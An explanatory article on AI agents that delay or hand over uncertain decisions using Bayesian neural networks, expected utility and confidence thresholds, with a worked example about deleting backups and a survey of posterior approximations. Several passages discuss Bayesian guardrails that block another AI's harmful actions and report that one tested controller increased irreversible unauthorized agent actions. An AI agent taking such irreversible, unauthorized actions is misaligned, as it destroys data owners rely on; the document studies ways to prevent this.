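# Delaying uncertain AI decisions with Bayesian neural networks and repeated multi-criteria evaluation

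## What it means for an AI system to delay a decision

An AI system delays a decision when it has an answer but does not yet act on it because its confidence in that answer is too low. One design for such a system has three parts. The first is a Bayesian neural network, which estimates how uncertain the system is. Its weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, have a probability distribution instead of fixed values. The second is a scoring procedure that repeatedly rates several possible outputs on criteria such as usefulness and reversibility. The third is a confidence threshold. The system acts on its answer only if its confidence reaches the threshold, and otherwise keeps evaluating or passes the decision to someone else.

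Delaying decisions matters in practice because of AI agents, which are systems, usually built around a large language model, that run commands, call software tools and change files. A person can ignore a bad answer from a chatbot, but an agent's bad command may destroy data before anyone sees it.

An agent might be asked to free disk space on a company's server. It finds a folder of old backups and can (A) delete the backups, (B) move them to cheaper storage or (C) delete only temporary files. Deleting the backups frees the most space at no cost but is irreversible. Moving them keeps the data but costs money. Deleting temporary files is harmless but may not free enough space. The agent doesn't know whether anyone still needs the backups.

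### Predictions and decisions

A prediction is an estimate of how probable something is, such as a 10% chance that someone needs the backups. A decision is a choice of action, which depends on both the probability and the value of the possible outcomes. At that 10% chance, it would be fine to delete image thumbnails that a program can regenerate, but not the only copy of the payroll. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, base their case for Bayesian agents on this separation. In their account, a language model supplies predictions, and the system around it chooses and carries out actions.

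The standard rule for choosing an action from predictions is to maximize expected utility. For each action, the agent multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adds the results, then takes the action with the highest total. Suppose that freeing the space is worth 10 points, losing backups someone needs subtracts 200, moving the backups to cheaper storage subtracts 4, and deleting only temporary files is worth 3. With a 10% chance that someone needs the backups, deleting them scores 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −10, moving them scores 6, and deleting the temporary files scores 3, so the agent should move the backups. At 1%, deleting the backups scores 8 and is the best action. Deleting and moving them tie at 2%. An agent that cannot tell whether the chance is 1% or 4% therefore has a reason to delay, because the best action depends on which is right. If it cannot tell whether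 the chance is 10% or 40%, it should move the backups either way.

### Prior and posterior

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise such a probability when evidence arrives. Suppose that people still need 20 of every 100 old backup folders on servers like this one. Before the agent looks at the folder, the chance that someone needs it is 20%, which is called the prior. The agent then reads the access log and finds that nobody has opened the folder for 90 days. Of the 100 folders, 80 go unopened for that long: 8 of the 20 that people need and 72 of the 80 that nobody needs. The chance that someone needs this folder therefore falls to 8 in 80, or 10%, which is called the posterior. In general, the posterior probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true.

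The posterior after one piece of evidence is the prior for the next. Suppose the agent then finds a scheduled restore test that names the folder, and such tests are nine times as common for needed folders as for the rest. The odds that the folder is needed rise from 1:9 to 9:9, or 50%, so the additional evidence has correctly made the agent less sure. This calculation assumes that the log and the test are independent within each kind of folder.

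In a Bayesian neural network, each hypothesis is a complete setting of the weights. Ordinary training ends with a single setting. Di Sipio (2025), in *Toward Ethical AI Through Bayesian Uncertainty in Neural Question Answering*, gives the textbook alternative, which starts with a prior over all settings and favors those that make the training data probable. The result is the posterior, p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) p(θ), where θ is the weights and D is the data. A posterior sample is one set of weights drawn from the posterior, which gives one complete network and one prediction. The predictive probability is the average over many such predictions. Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for large networks, so practical systems approximate it.

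Averaging predictions from several theories can hide a serious risk. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare the posterior to a committee whose members each hold a theory that fits the data, though only one is right and nobody knows which. If nine equally plausible members put the chance of harm at 1% and the tenth puts it at 90%, the average is only 9.9%, even though the tenth may be right. They propose finding a theory that is both plausible and pessimistic, by choosing the one with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm, and rejecting an action if that theory makes harm too probable. They prove that, after enough independent observations from the same source, this theory's estimate of harm is at least as high as the true one. The proof assumes that the true theory had a nonzero prior probability, and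 it does not establish how many observations are enough.

### What a system can do instead of acting

An AI system defers a decision when it does not immediately act on its own answer. Deferral can be a delay, in which the system computes more or waits for new evidence, or a handover, in which a person or another system makes the decision.

Computing more means drawing more posterior samples, generating more options or scoring the existing ones again. This helps when the first calculation was too short or too noisy, but it adds no facts. For example, a system cannot determine whether the accounts department still needs last year's backups by processing the same directory listing a hundred more times.

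Facts of that kind have to come from outside the agent, but it can often go and get them. *Before Agents Decide* (2026) borrows Kirsh and Maglio's 1994 distinction between epistemic actions, which uncover information (such as reading the access log), and pragmatic actions, which advance the task (such as moving the folder). It proposes that an agent should judge whether its evidence is ready for the decision before taking any pragmatic action. Papamarkou and colleagues add that another query is worth making only if the expected gain from the answer exceeds the loss from making the query. If there is a 10% chance that someone needs the backups, the disk agent's best option without asking is to move them, for 6 points. If it first asks the folder's owner and the answer is reliable, it will delete the backups in nine cases out of ten (10 points) and move them in the tenth (6 points), for an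 average of 9.6. Asking is therefore worth up to 3.6 points. If the disk is about to fill and waiting would lose more than that, the agent should move the backups without asking.

Handover suits cases where someone else knows more or has the authority to take the risk. In *ReDAct* (2026), a small language model proposes each action. When its uncertainty score is too high, a larger model proposes an action instead, and the system accepts it unconditionally. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) compares ways to choose which images a classifier should leave to a human expert. One of them sets a threshold on the uncertainty of a Bayesian neural network. The choice of recipient matters because a larger model may reason better about the folder but has no more access than the small one to what the auditors asked for last week.

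Delaying a decision can also cause harm. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a guardrail that withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the chance of harm by more than a chosen margin, compared with abstaining. The paper notes that when abstaining is itself risky, the threshold needs separate analysis and an agent needs a conservative default action. For the disk agent, the default might be option C, since deleting temporary files gives the owner time to reply.

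### The sequence of steps

In the full design, the decision about the backups would pass through six steps.

1. The system estimates its uncertainty. Twenty posterior samples might put the chance that someone needs the backups anywhere from 1% to 45%. The spread reflects epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty from lack of knowledge that more data could reduce.
2. It generates candidates, the outputs or actions among which it will choose. Here they are A, B and C.
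3. It scores each candidate on each criterion, for example space freed, cost and reversibility. An aggregation rule turns the scores into a ranking. The points in the example above are one such rule, with everything in a single currency.
4. It repeats the evaluation, with a fresh posterior sample or a fresh set of scores each time, and keeps a tally. Suppose that B comes first in 14 rounds out of 20 and A in the other 6.
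5. It compares its confidence with the threshold. If the designers take the share of rounds as the measure of confidence, B stands at 70%, and a threshold of 90% would hold it back.
6. It acts if the leading candidate clears the threshold. Otherwise it runs more rounds, looks for evidence or hands the decision over. In this case a message to the folder's owner would probably do more than another 20 rounds.

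A share of 70% for B measures how stable the ranking is, not how likely B is to be the right choice, and a stable ranking can still be wrong. For example, Di Sipio reports that on a set of 30 simple quiz questions, a language model with a Bayesian final layer gave a wrong answer with high confidence. A confidence threshold would not catch such an error. Later steps also cannot repair earlier ones. If the system never generates option B, scoring cannot select it.

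### Origins and existing combinations

The option to decline to answer is older than the Bayesian neural network. C. K. Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970 on automatic character recognition introduced a reject option, which lets a classifier set aside an unclear case instead of guessing. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, credit MacKay (1992) and Neal (1995) with first developing Bayesian neural networks. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) combined the two ideas in a network that has a distribution over its weights and passes uncertain cases to an outside decision-maker.

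No published system appears to combine all three parts of the design, although the relevant work spans several fields and one may exist under another name. Some researchers have combined two. Di Sipio adapted the language model BERT to multiple-choice questions, gave it an approximate posterior over its final layer, and let it abstain when its confidence fell below a threshold. Accuracy on the remaining questions rose as the model abstained more often, but the same was true of the ordinary version, and the Bayesian one did only slightly better. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a Bayesian guardrail that would block another AI's action if its probability of harm crossed a threshold. The guardrail checks candidate actions against only one criterion, harm.

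Work on multiple criteria tends to use Bayesian networks, which are easily confused with Bayesian neural networks. A Bayesian network is a graph of variables with a table of probabilities for each, and it need not involve a neural network. *Multicriteria decision support under uncertainty* (Cebesoy, Tuncer Şakar and Yet, 2024) combines Bayesian networks with PROMETHEE, a method that ranks options by comparing them in pairs on each criterion. *Scalable Bayesian–XAI Framework for Multi-Objective Decision-Making in Uncertain Dynamic Systems* (Salem and Khalil, 2026) adds repeated evaluation. As new data arrive, its system updates its probability estimates, weighs several objectives again and discards actions that break a constraint. It always picks the best permitted action and has no rule for withholding a decision. The test is also weak evidence, since it relied on 370 synthetic observations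 that the framework's own equations generated.

Papamarkou and colleagues propose a controller whose design comes closest to the whole sequence. It coordinates the language models and maintains probabilistic beliefs about the task itself. In one example, a production system has failed because of a memory leak, a race condition (a fault in the timing of parallel processes) or a change in an external interface. Separate agents inspect the logs and the recent code. The controller uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each cause from their reports, with an exponent that reduces the influence of unreliable agents. It can stop once one cause passes the user's confidence threshold, and it can call a human operator if uncertainty stays high.

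This design puts the probabilities in the controller, whereas the design with a Bayesian neural network puts them in the network's weights. Papamarkou and colleagues chose the controller because they think computing a posterior over the weights of a large language model would take too much computation. They offer their examples as starting points and have not tested them as a system. They also warn that any design that repeats its evaluation becomes overconfident if its controller counts several calls to the same model as independent evidence, because the answers are correlated.

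*Agents' Last Doubt* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes SURE-Act, the closest system with test results, which is built for agents that use software tools. At each turn, a small controller scores up to four kinds of action: asking the user, searching for information, making a change the agent can undo, and making one it cannot. The score is predicted success minus penalties for interaction and for critical errors, meaning irreversible actions without the required authorization. To train the controller, the team copied a simulated environment at 1,036 decision points, forced each permitted kind of action for one turn, let the agent finish the task on its own, and recorded 3,115 outcomes. In use, after the controller chooses the same kind of action three times in a row, the agent continues without it.

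The average benchmark score rose modestly on 89 families of unfamiliar tasks, by between 0.022 and 0.058 depending on the language model. For scale, two rival decision rules scored about 0.30 in a separate comparison. For two of the three models, the confidence interval for the gain across task families included zero. The withdrawal rule seems to account for much of the gain. On tasks from the development pool, the controller without that rule intervened at 93% of decision points and lowered the score by 0.071; with the rule it intervened at 23% and raised the score by 0.034. A comparison with a fixed schedule of interventions left it unclear whether the learned scores helped. The training labels were also unstable, which is a good reason not to trust a single evaluation. Over three repeated labelling runs, the best action changed at 345 of 725 decision points.

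SURE-Act has no Bayesian neural network or confidence threshold. Its stopping rule returns control to the unaided agent, whereas a cautious design would turn to a person. Critical errors became more frequent in every evaluation of the final controller that reported them. Liu and colleagues therefore present their finding as one about task competence and do not claim that the system is safer.

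## How a Bayesian neural network represents what it does not know

An ordinary neural network would give the disk agent one estimate of the chance that someone still needs the backups. A Bayesian neural network gives one estimate for each posterior sample, and how much these estimates differ depends on the training data. If the data contained thousands of thumbnail folders and only a handful of payroll archives, the estimates would probably be similar for thumbnail folders but differ for payroll archives.

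Drawing those samples is the hard part. Every practical method takes shortcuts, and most of the shortcuts lose some of the disagreement.

### The predictive integral

Let x be the network's input, such as a folder's access log and file types, and let y be the outcome, such as whether someone needs the folder. Each setting of the weights θ gives its own probability, p(y | x, θ). The predictive probability is the average of these over the posterior:

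p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

The formula takes every possible setting of the weights, multiplies its prediction by its posterior probability and adds up the results.

Nobody can compute this sum for a large network. Networks are nonlinear, so algebra gives no shortcut, and there are too many settings to check one by one. A million weights with only two trial values each would give 2 to the power of 1,000,000 settings. The posterior probabilities are also hard to compute, because multiplying the prior by the probability of the data gives only relative values. Turning these into probabilities means dividing by p(D), which is another sum over all settings.

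The posterior also has an awkward shape, with many separate peaks, or modes. Some are duplicates, because reordering the 20 units of a hidden layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the network's output. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 possible orders. Other modes matter for uncertainty because they hold networks that fit the training data equally well but disagree about new cases.

In practice, systems replace the integral with an average over a limited number S of posterior samples:

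p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/S) × [p(y | x, θ₁) + … + p(y | x, θ_S)]

This works well if the samples represent the posterior. If they all come from one small part of it, the average can be badly wrong even though the samples give similar predictions.

### Five samples with the same average

Suppose five posterior samples give probabilities of 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.45 and 0.60 that someone needs the backups. The predictive probability is their mean, 0.244. If five samples from a different network all gave 0.244, the predictive probability would be the same, so maximizing expected utility would lead to the same action.

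The two cases still call for different responses. In the first, the training data do not establish how often people need folders like this one, and more examples might help. In the second, the samples all give similar estimates that people need about one such folder in four. More examples of the same kind would not help, because the remaining uncertainty is about which of these folders people need.

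To calculate the value of the extra information, suppose the folder is less important, so that losing it subtracts 20 points instead of 200, and the other values are the same as in the earlier example. Deleting it scores 10 − 20p, where p is the chance that someone needs it, and moving it scores 6, so deletion is better whenever p is below 0.2. Deletion scores higher under three of the five disagreeing samples, but at their mean of 0.244 it scores only 5.12, so the agent should move the folder. A majority vote would wrongly choose deletion because it ignores how low deletion would score if one of the other two samples were right. If the agent could find out which sample was right before acting, its expected score would rise from 6 to 7.72. This gain would be zero if all five samples were identical.

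Asking the owner would help whether or not the samples agree, since a reliable answer would raise the expected score from 6 to 9.02. Uncertainty that is aleatoric for a network with access only to logs and file types can disappear once someone supplies a different kind of information. Gillis and Trappenberg therefore treat the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty as a modeling convention that depends on the type of model and its inputs. Measures such as entropy and mutual information summarize the spread of the samples as a single number.

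### Drawing samples from the posterior

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is the standard reference method. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) compares it to simulating a particle that slides over a surface. The particle's position is the current setting of the weights, and lower ground means higher posterior probability. The algorithm gives the particle a random push and uses the slope of the surface to follow its path in many small steps. It then accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that corrects for errors in the simulated path. It discards the early points and keeps the later ones as posterior samples. Neither the slope nor the rule requires p(D), since both depend only on relative probabilities.

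With unlimited running time, HMC samples follow the true posterior. The system stores a complete copy of the network for each sample and runs every copy to make a prediction. Producing the samples takes far more computation, because each small step requires a pass through all the training data. The typical failure is stopping before the particle has explored enough of the surface, which leaves the samples too similar.

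A related method that needs less computation, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), adds random noise to ordinary training steps and saves the weights at intervals. Each step uses only a small batch of the data. Izmailov and colleagues point out that such methods are biased because they omit the accept-or-reject rule and the choice of batch adds more noise.

### Fitting a simpler distribution

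Variational inference turns the problem into one of optimization. The designer chooses a simple family of distributions q(θ), usually a separate bell curve for each weight, which is the "mean-field" version. Training adjusts the center and width of each curve to maximize the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

ELBO(q) = E_q[log p(D | θ)] − KL(q(θ) ‖ p(θ)) = log p(D) − KL(q(θ) ‖ p(θ | D))

E_q is an average over weights drawn from q, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Training maximizes the middle expression, which rewards weights that fit the data and penalizes q's distance from the prior. In the expression on the right, log p(D) does not depend on q, so a higher ELBO means that q is closer to the posterior.

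The system stores two numbers per weight instead of one. To make a prediction, it draws several settings of the weights from q and runs the network once with each. The approximation q typically fails by settling on one mode of the posterior, because this form of the divergence penalizes q heavily for including settings that the posterior makes improbable but only slightly for leaving out a whole region that the posterior favors. Using a separate curve for each weight also ignores how the weights depend on each other.

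Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) proved in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* that mean-field inference does not model the data at all when a network is very wide and has an odd activation function. The activation function is the function each unit applies to its input, and it is odd if reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output.

The Laplace approximation starts with an ordinary trained network. Training has brought the weights to a peak of the posterior, θ̂, and the method measures how steeply the probability falls away from that peak in each direction. It then uses a Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional version of a bell curve, with its center at the peak:

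q(θ) = N(θ̂, H⁻¹)

H is the matrix of second derivatives of −log p(D, θ) at θ̂. Where the peak is sharp, H is large and the distribution is narrow. The system stores the trained weights and H, then draws samples from the Gaussian or applies a formula that gives the average directly. For a network with a million weights, the full matrix would have a trillion entries, so software approximates it or restricts it to a few of the weights. The method describes only one peak and assumes it is symmetrical.

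SWAG (stochastic weight averaging Gaussian) also fits a Gaussian around one peak. It computes the Gaussian's center and spread from the weights that the network passes through late in training.

### Dropout, ensembles and last-layer methods

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on when the network makes predictions, so every run uses a different selection, and it treats the runs as posterior samples. The method stores only one network and adds no training computation, but each prediction requires one run per sample. Because all the samples are thinned-out copies of the same network, their predictions tend to be too similar. How much they differ also depends on the dropout rate, which the designer may have picked for other reasons.

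A deep ensemble is several networks of the same design that start training from different random weights. The system stores and runs all of them and averages their predictions. Five members therefore need about five times as much computation as one network, both in training and in use. Gillis and Trappenberg report that five is a common number and that adding more brings diminishing returns. Sharing weights to reduce the computation can make the members too similar to be useful as an ensemble. Later research found that the members of BatchEnsemble, which share most of their weights, made nearly identical predictions.

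Last-layer methods keep one fixed set of weights for most of the network and place a distribution only on the weights of the final layer. This makes the Laplace matrix small enough to handle, and a developer can add the distribution to a finished network without retraining. The compute-intensive early layers run once per prediction. Di Sipio's quiz-answering model used a last-layer method.

The early layers convert the input into features, and a last-layer method treats those features as certain. If a payroll archive and a folder of thumbnails get the same features, they also get the same prediction and the same uncertainty, whatever the distribution over the final layer. One variant, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), reduces this problem by constraining the early layers so that the features of unfamiliar inputs stay far from those of the training data. Its final layer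 becomes less certain as that distance grows.

### Why one mode understates uncertainty

The five earlier samples could come from networks near two different modes, with 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10 from one and 0.45 and 0.60 from the other. A method that explores only the first mode would put the chance between 2% and 10%, with a mean of 5.7%. For the less important folder, deletion would then score 8.87 against 6 for moving. Deletion would also score higher in all three samples, so the decision would pass any confidence threshold.

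Wilson and Izmailov (2021), in *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, illustrate the same effect on a small regression problem. As a reference, they ran ten HMC chains (separate runs of the sampler) with 500 samples each. Adding ensemble members brought predictions much closer to the reference, while adding samples from a variational approximation barely did, because networks near the same mode behave alike. A practical system can usually use only 10 to 100 networks, so they argue that these should come from different modes. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025) raises the same concern about the Laplace approximation, which represents one mode, and variational inference, which typically captures a few at most.

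Izmailov and colleagues compared the variation within each HMC chain with the variation between chains. By a standard diagnostic, a single chain captured nearly the full variety of predictions for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on an image task and 98% on a text task. Because a single chain is very unlikely to jump between isolated modes, the posterior must contain connected regions in which networks make quite different predictions, not only isolated peaks. A Gaussian centered on one peak would miss much of such a region, so the lost disagreement comes partly from the shape of the approximation, not just from the number of modes it covers.

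### How the methods compare in tests

The study by Izmailov and colleagues remains the main evidence about what a close approximation to the posterior would achieve. Its largest test trained a 20-layer image network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The team ran three HMC chains on 512 specialized processors and kept 240 samples from each. Each sample took 70,248 small steps. The run required as much computation as 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training, so HMC is impractical for such networks.

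On images similar to the training data, HMC had better accuracy and log-likelihood than every alternative, including an ensemble of 50 networks. Log-likelihood is higher when a model gives the true outcome a high probability, and it drops sharply when the model is confident and wrong. Calibration was about equal across the methods except for the single ordinary network, which did worst.

The team also tested whether low confidence could identify images from outside the training set. They measured how often a familiar image received higher confidence than an unfamiliar one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the unfamiliar images were photographs of house numbers, HMC scored 0.881, the ensemble 0.853 and a specialized detector 0.991. When they came from a collection much like CIFAR-10, HMC scored 0.857, the ensemble 0.853 and the detector 0.882. For a system that must detect unfamiliar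 cases, adding such a detector would probably help more than refining the posterior.

When the team corrupted the test images in 16 ways, at five levels of intensity, HMC became the worst of the methods in both accuracy and log-likelihood. At high intensities, even a single ordinary network beat it. Lowering the "temperature", which artificially sharpens the posterior, improved HMC's performance on corrupted images. Distribution shift is one of the main reasons to build a system that delays decisions, so this result counts against the assumption that a more exact posterior is always safer.

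A sampler with less computing power may not do well even on familiar data. In *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Sheinkman and Wade (2025) compared HMC with mean-field variational inference on a curve with one input and one output, using 500 noisy training points. HMC was more accurate at every width they tried, from 20 to 2,000 units, but its uncertainty intervals were too narrow, more so than those of variational inference, which researchers usually consider the overconfident method. They suggest that the sampler may have explored the posterior poorly.

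They also trained the networks on the middle of the curve and tested them on the ends. In wide networks, HMC's intervals at the ends contained almost none of the true values. Variational inference did better with ReLU, a common activation function, but with a sigmoid function and 1,000 or more units its predictions no longer reflected the data, as the proof by Coker and colleagues predicts. Going from one hidden layer to six also multiplied HMC's training time by more than 15 with ReLU and by more than 30 with sigmoid. These were toy networks on artificial data, so the results are better evidence of how the methods can fail than of how often they do.

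*On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) is a more useful comparison for a team deciding what to build. It tests whether an ensemble improves if every member also has a distribution around its own weights. The researchers trained 30 networks for each combination of model and dataset, using two image collections, film reviews and data on the properties of molecules. They formed ensembles of 2, 5, 10 and 20 members and gave each member a distribution using SWAG, a last-layer Laplace approximation or a more flexible version of that approximation.

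Whether adding a distribution around each network helped depended on the size of the ensemble. The team ranked five methods from 1 (best) to 5 on the probability they gave to the true outcomes. For single networks, SWAG had an average rank of 1.4 and the plain network 4.6. With five members, the ranks were 2.4 and 2.7. With 20, the plain ensemble led with 2.2, and SWAG had 3.1. Drawing more samples did not close the gap, but shrinking the added distributions usually improved the large ensembles. The ensembles with added distributions remained slightly better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, but generally performed worse on familiar ones as a result. Adding distributions is therefore worth considering when a team can train only one or two networks, but if it can train ten, a plain ensemble is probably the better choice.

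The table gives ratings for the main methods from Gillis and Trappenberg's survey, which compiles many such comparisons. It lists computing requirements as multiples of those for one ordinary network. M is the number of ensemble members, and S is the number of samples.

| Method | Training cost | Prediction cost | Detecting unfamiliar inputs | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | M | M | High | High |
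| SNGP | 1, plus the constraint on early layers | 1 | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Variational inference | 2 | S | Medium | Medium |
| HMC and related samplers | Very high | S | Medium | Medium |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | S | Medium | Medium |
| Last-layer Laplace | One step after training | 1, plus the matrix | Low | Medium |

The ratings are a rough guide. The survey defines "high" as comparable to deep ensembles, so ensembles get the top rating by definition, and it draws on studies with different networks and datasets. The rating for HMC rests on Izmailov and colleagues, whose HMC networks were slightly better than the ensemble at detecting unfamiliar images but much worse on corrupted ones, a difference that a one-word rating can't show. Gillis and Trappenberg themselves caution that ensembles' lead narrows once each member is well calibrated, and that fair comparisons should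 give every method the same amount of computation.

Several methods that have no posterior over weights also receive a high rating in the survey for detecting unfamiliar inputs. They use one network and measure how far the features of a new input lie from those of the training data. They would suit an agent that has to respond quickly, although Gillis and Trappenberg note that the methods' reliability depends on the architecture and on training choices. These methods also cannot represent disagreement between explanations of the same data, such as the two groups of samples in the backup example.

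### Whether deep ensembles count as Bayesian

Wilson and Izmailov (2020) argue in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* that a deep ensemble approximates the predictive integral using a few well-chosen points. They were responding to the many researchers who took the success of ensembles as evidence that Bayesian methods do not work well for neural networks. When deep ensembles became popular in 2017, their inventors had presented them as an alternative to Bayesian methods.

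In their 2021 essay they add that every method for large networks is approximate, so it makes little sense to exclude ensembles for being inexact. They propose ranking methods by how closely each approximates the true predictive probability. The HMC study supports their view. The ensemble's predictions were closer to those of HMC than mean-field variational inference's were, so by this measure the ensemble was the more Bayesian of the two.

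Others require more than similar predictions before calling an ensemble Bayesian. Ordinary ensemble training has no step that makes the members follow the posterior. Wild and colleagues analyzed an idealized version of this training with a fixed prior and concluded that ensembles are Bayesian only if the members train together, with an explicit term that pushes them apart.

*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) reaches a different conclusion by learning the prior from the data, an approach called empirical Bayes, instead of fixing it in advance. The proof maximizes the ELBO over both the prior and q. The fit term is highest when q contains only settings that fit the training data as well as possible, and the penalty for distance from the prior is zero when the prior equals q. Both conditions can hold at once, so an optimal prior puts all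 its probability on best-fitting networks.

An ensemble is such a prior if every member has reached the best possible fit. The posterior then equals the prior, because all the settings that the prior allows fit the data equally well, and averaging the ensemble's predictions gives the predictive probability exactly. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues see no contradiction with Wild and colleagues, since the two analyses treat the prior differently.

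The proof is valid under its assumptions, but it supports a weaker claim than the title suggests. Its prior comes from the data it is supposed to precede. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that such a prior may be too strong, because it makes Bayesian inference trivial. A single best-fitting network also meets both conditions, so the proof cannot explain why five networks estimate uncertainty better than one. In practice, people often stop training before reaching the best possible fit, to avoid memorizing noise.

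It is also uncertain how much of an ensemble's benefit comes from disagreement among its networks. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues cite a finding by Abe and colleagues that a single larger network with the same accuracy as an ensemble estimates uncertainty about equally well. If that holds generally, a developer could spend the same money on one larger network. That network would give a good predictive probability but only one sample, so the system could not distinguish the backup example's five disagreeing estimates from five identical ones.

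### Whether a prior over weights means anything

A more basic criticism is that people have no prior beliefs about individual weights in a network, though they can have reasonable ones about how often backups turn out to be useful. Designers generally use a bell curve centered on zero as the prior for every weight because it is convenient.

Gelada and Buckman, in an early version of a blog post on the subject, argue that such priors may make the resulting uncertainty meaningless. Large networks can fit almost anything, including training sets with deliberately wrong labels. For any set of correct examples, there is therefore one network that fits them and is also right about new cases, and another that fits them and is wrong about new cases. Both explain the data perfectly, so Bayes' rule leaves the ratio between them where the prior put it:

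p(good | D) / p(bad | D) = p(good) / p(bad)

If the prior gives about the same probability to two networks that fit the training data equally well, the posterior will too, however many examples there are. In the backup example, two networks might both fit every folder in the training data, but one might correctly predict that people need old payroll archives and the other that they do not. Gelada and Buckman suspect that common priors behave like this, because bell curves give similar probability to nearby weights and training usually moves weights only a short distance, whether the labels are right or wrong. They suggest that Bayesian neural networks may work in practice only because the approximations stay far from the true posterior. They describe this part of the argument as speculation.

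One reply is that a prior over weights is also a prior over functions. Once a designer has chosen the architecture, random weights produce some input-output patterns far more often than others, and Wilson and Izmailov argue that this tendency helps networks generalize. The ratio above compares two settings of the weights, whereas the predictive integral adds up whole regions of settings. If many more settings behave like the good network than like the bad one, the good predictions will dominate the integral even when any two settings are equally probable. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* also puts less emphasis on the prior, arguing that the distinctive feature of a Bayesian approach is averaging over settings instead of picking one.

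The HMC study tested the suspicion about approximations more directly. The most faithful approximation performed best on familiar data, whereas it should have performed badly if the true posterior were useless. The form of the prior made little difference. On film reviews, three families of prior gave accuracies between 86.3% and 86.9%, which Izmailov and colleagues take as a sign that the architecture matters more than the form of the prior. This evidence is strong but not conclusive, because later researchers, as Jordahn and colleagues note, have questioned whether the chains explored the whole posterior.

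The same study offers a possible explanation for why such crude priors work. A wide prior over weights favors networks that make very confident predictions, and the training data do not counteract this preference because confident networks can fit them perfectly. Individual samples may therefore be badly overconfident even though their average is well calibrated. For some test images, the probability assigned to the correct class varied between nearly 0 and nearly 1 across successive samples. A system that relied on a single posterior sample would share that sample's overconfidence.

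The criticism is harder to answer for distribution shift. Suppose the input includes a field for legal holds, which forbid deletion, and the field was blank for every folder in the training data. The data then provides no information about the weights attached to that field, so they keep their prior distribution. When a folder with a legal hold appears, those weights add arbitrary amounts to each sample's prediction. Ordinary training usually penalizes large weights, which would push these weights toward zero, and the network would ignore the field.

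The results on corrupted images give little support for relying on arbitrary predictions to help a system that can defer, though such predictions might be an advantage if the samples disagreed enough to trigger a delay. HMC had the worst accuracy and log-likelihood of the methods, so any additional disagreement did not make up for its additional errors.

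## Turning disagreement between networks into an uncertainty score

A system that delays uncertain decisions must reduce its posterior samples to a single number before applying a threshold. In the backup example, the five samples give probabilities of 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.45 and 0.60 that someone needs the folder, with a mean of 0.244. Some scores use only the mean, while others measure how much the samples differ.

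### The main scores

The simplest score is the highest predictive probability, here 0.756 for "nobody needs the folder". Another score, the margin, is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely outcomes, here 0.756 − 0.244 = 0.512. A low value of either score means high uncertainty.

Predictive entropy uses the probabilities of all the outcomes:

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and the maximum for two outcomes is 0.693 nats, or one bit. The folder's entropy is 0.556 nats.

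With two outcomes, these three scores always rank cases in the same order, so the choice between them only affects where to set the threshold. With more outcomes, their rankings can differ. Suppose an agent has to work out which of three departments owns a folder. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give a margin of 0 and an entropy of 0.693. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give a margin of 0.25 and an entropy of 1.040, so this case is less uncertain by margin but more uncertain by entropy. In both cases, the most likely department has a 50% chance of being wrong, so if the agent only has to name one, the highest predictive probability is the relevant score.

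All three give the same result for the five samples above as for five samples of 0.244, because the mean is the same. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.056 for the disagreeing samples and zero for the identical ones.

### Splitting entropy into two parts

Entropy can also measure disagreement. Let p̄ be the average of S predictions, p₁ to p_S. Replacing the p̄ outside the logarithm with the average that defines it gives

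H(p̄) = −(1/S) Σ_s Σ_y p_s(y) log p̄(y)

Since log p̄(y) = log p_s(y) − log[p_s(y) / p̄(y)], this splits into

H(p̄) = (1/S) Σ_s H(p_s) + (1/S) Σ_s KL(p_s ‖ p̄)

The total entropy is the average entropy of the individual predictions plus their average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the mean prediction. That average divergence is the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of sample. It measures how much, on average, learning which sample was right would reduce the agent's uncertainty about the outcome.

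The five samples have entropies of 0.098, 0.199, 0.325, 0.688 and 0.673 nats, which average 0.397. Subtracting this from the total of 0.556 leaves a mutual information of 0.159.

| Score | Five disagreeing samples | Five samples of 0.244 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest predictive probability | 0.756 | 0.756 |
| Margin | 0.512 | 0.512 |
| Predictive entropy (total) | 0.556 | 0.556 |
| Average entropy | 0.397 | 0.556 |
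| Mutual information | 0.159 | 0 |
| Variance across samples | 0.056 | 0 |

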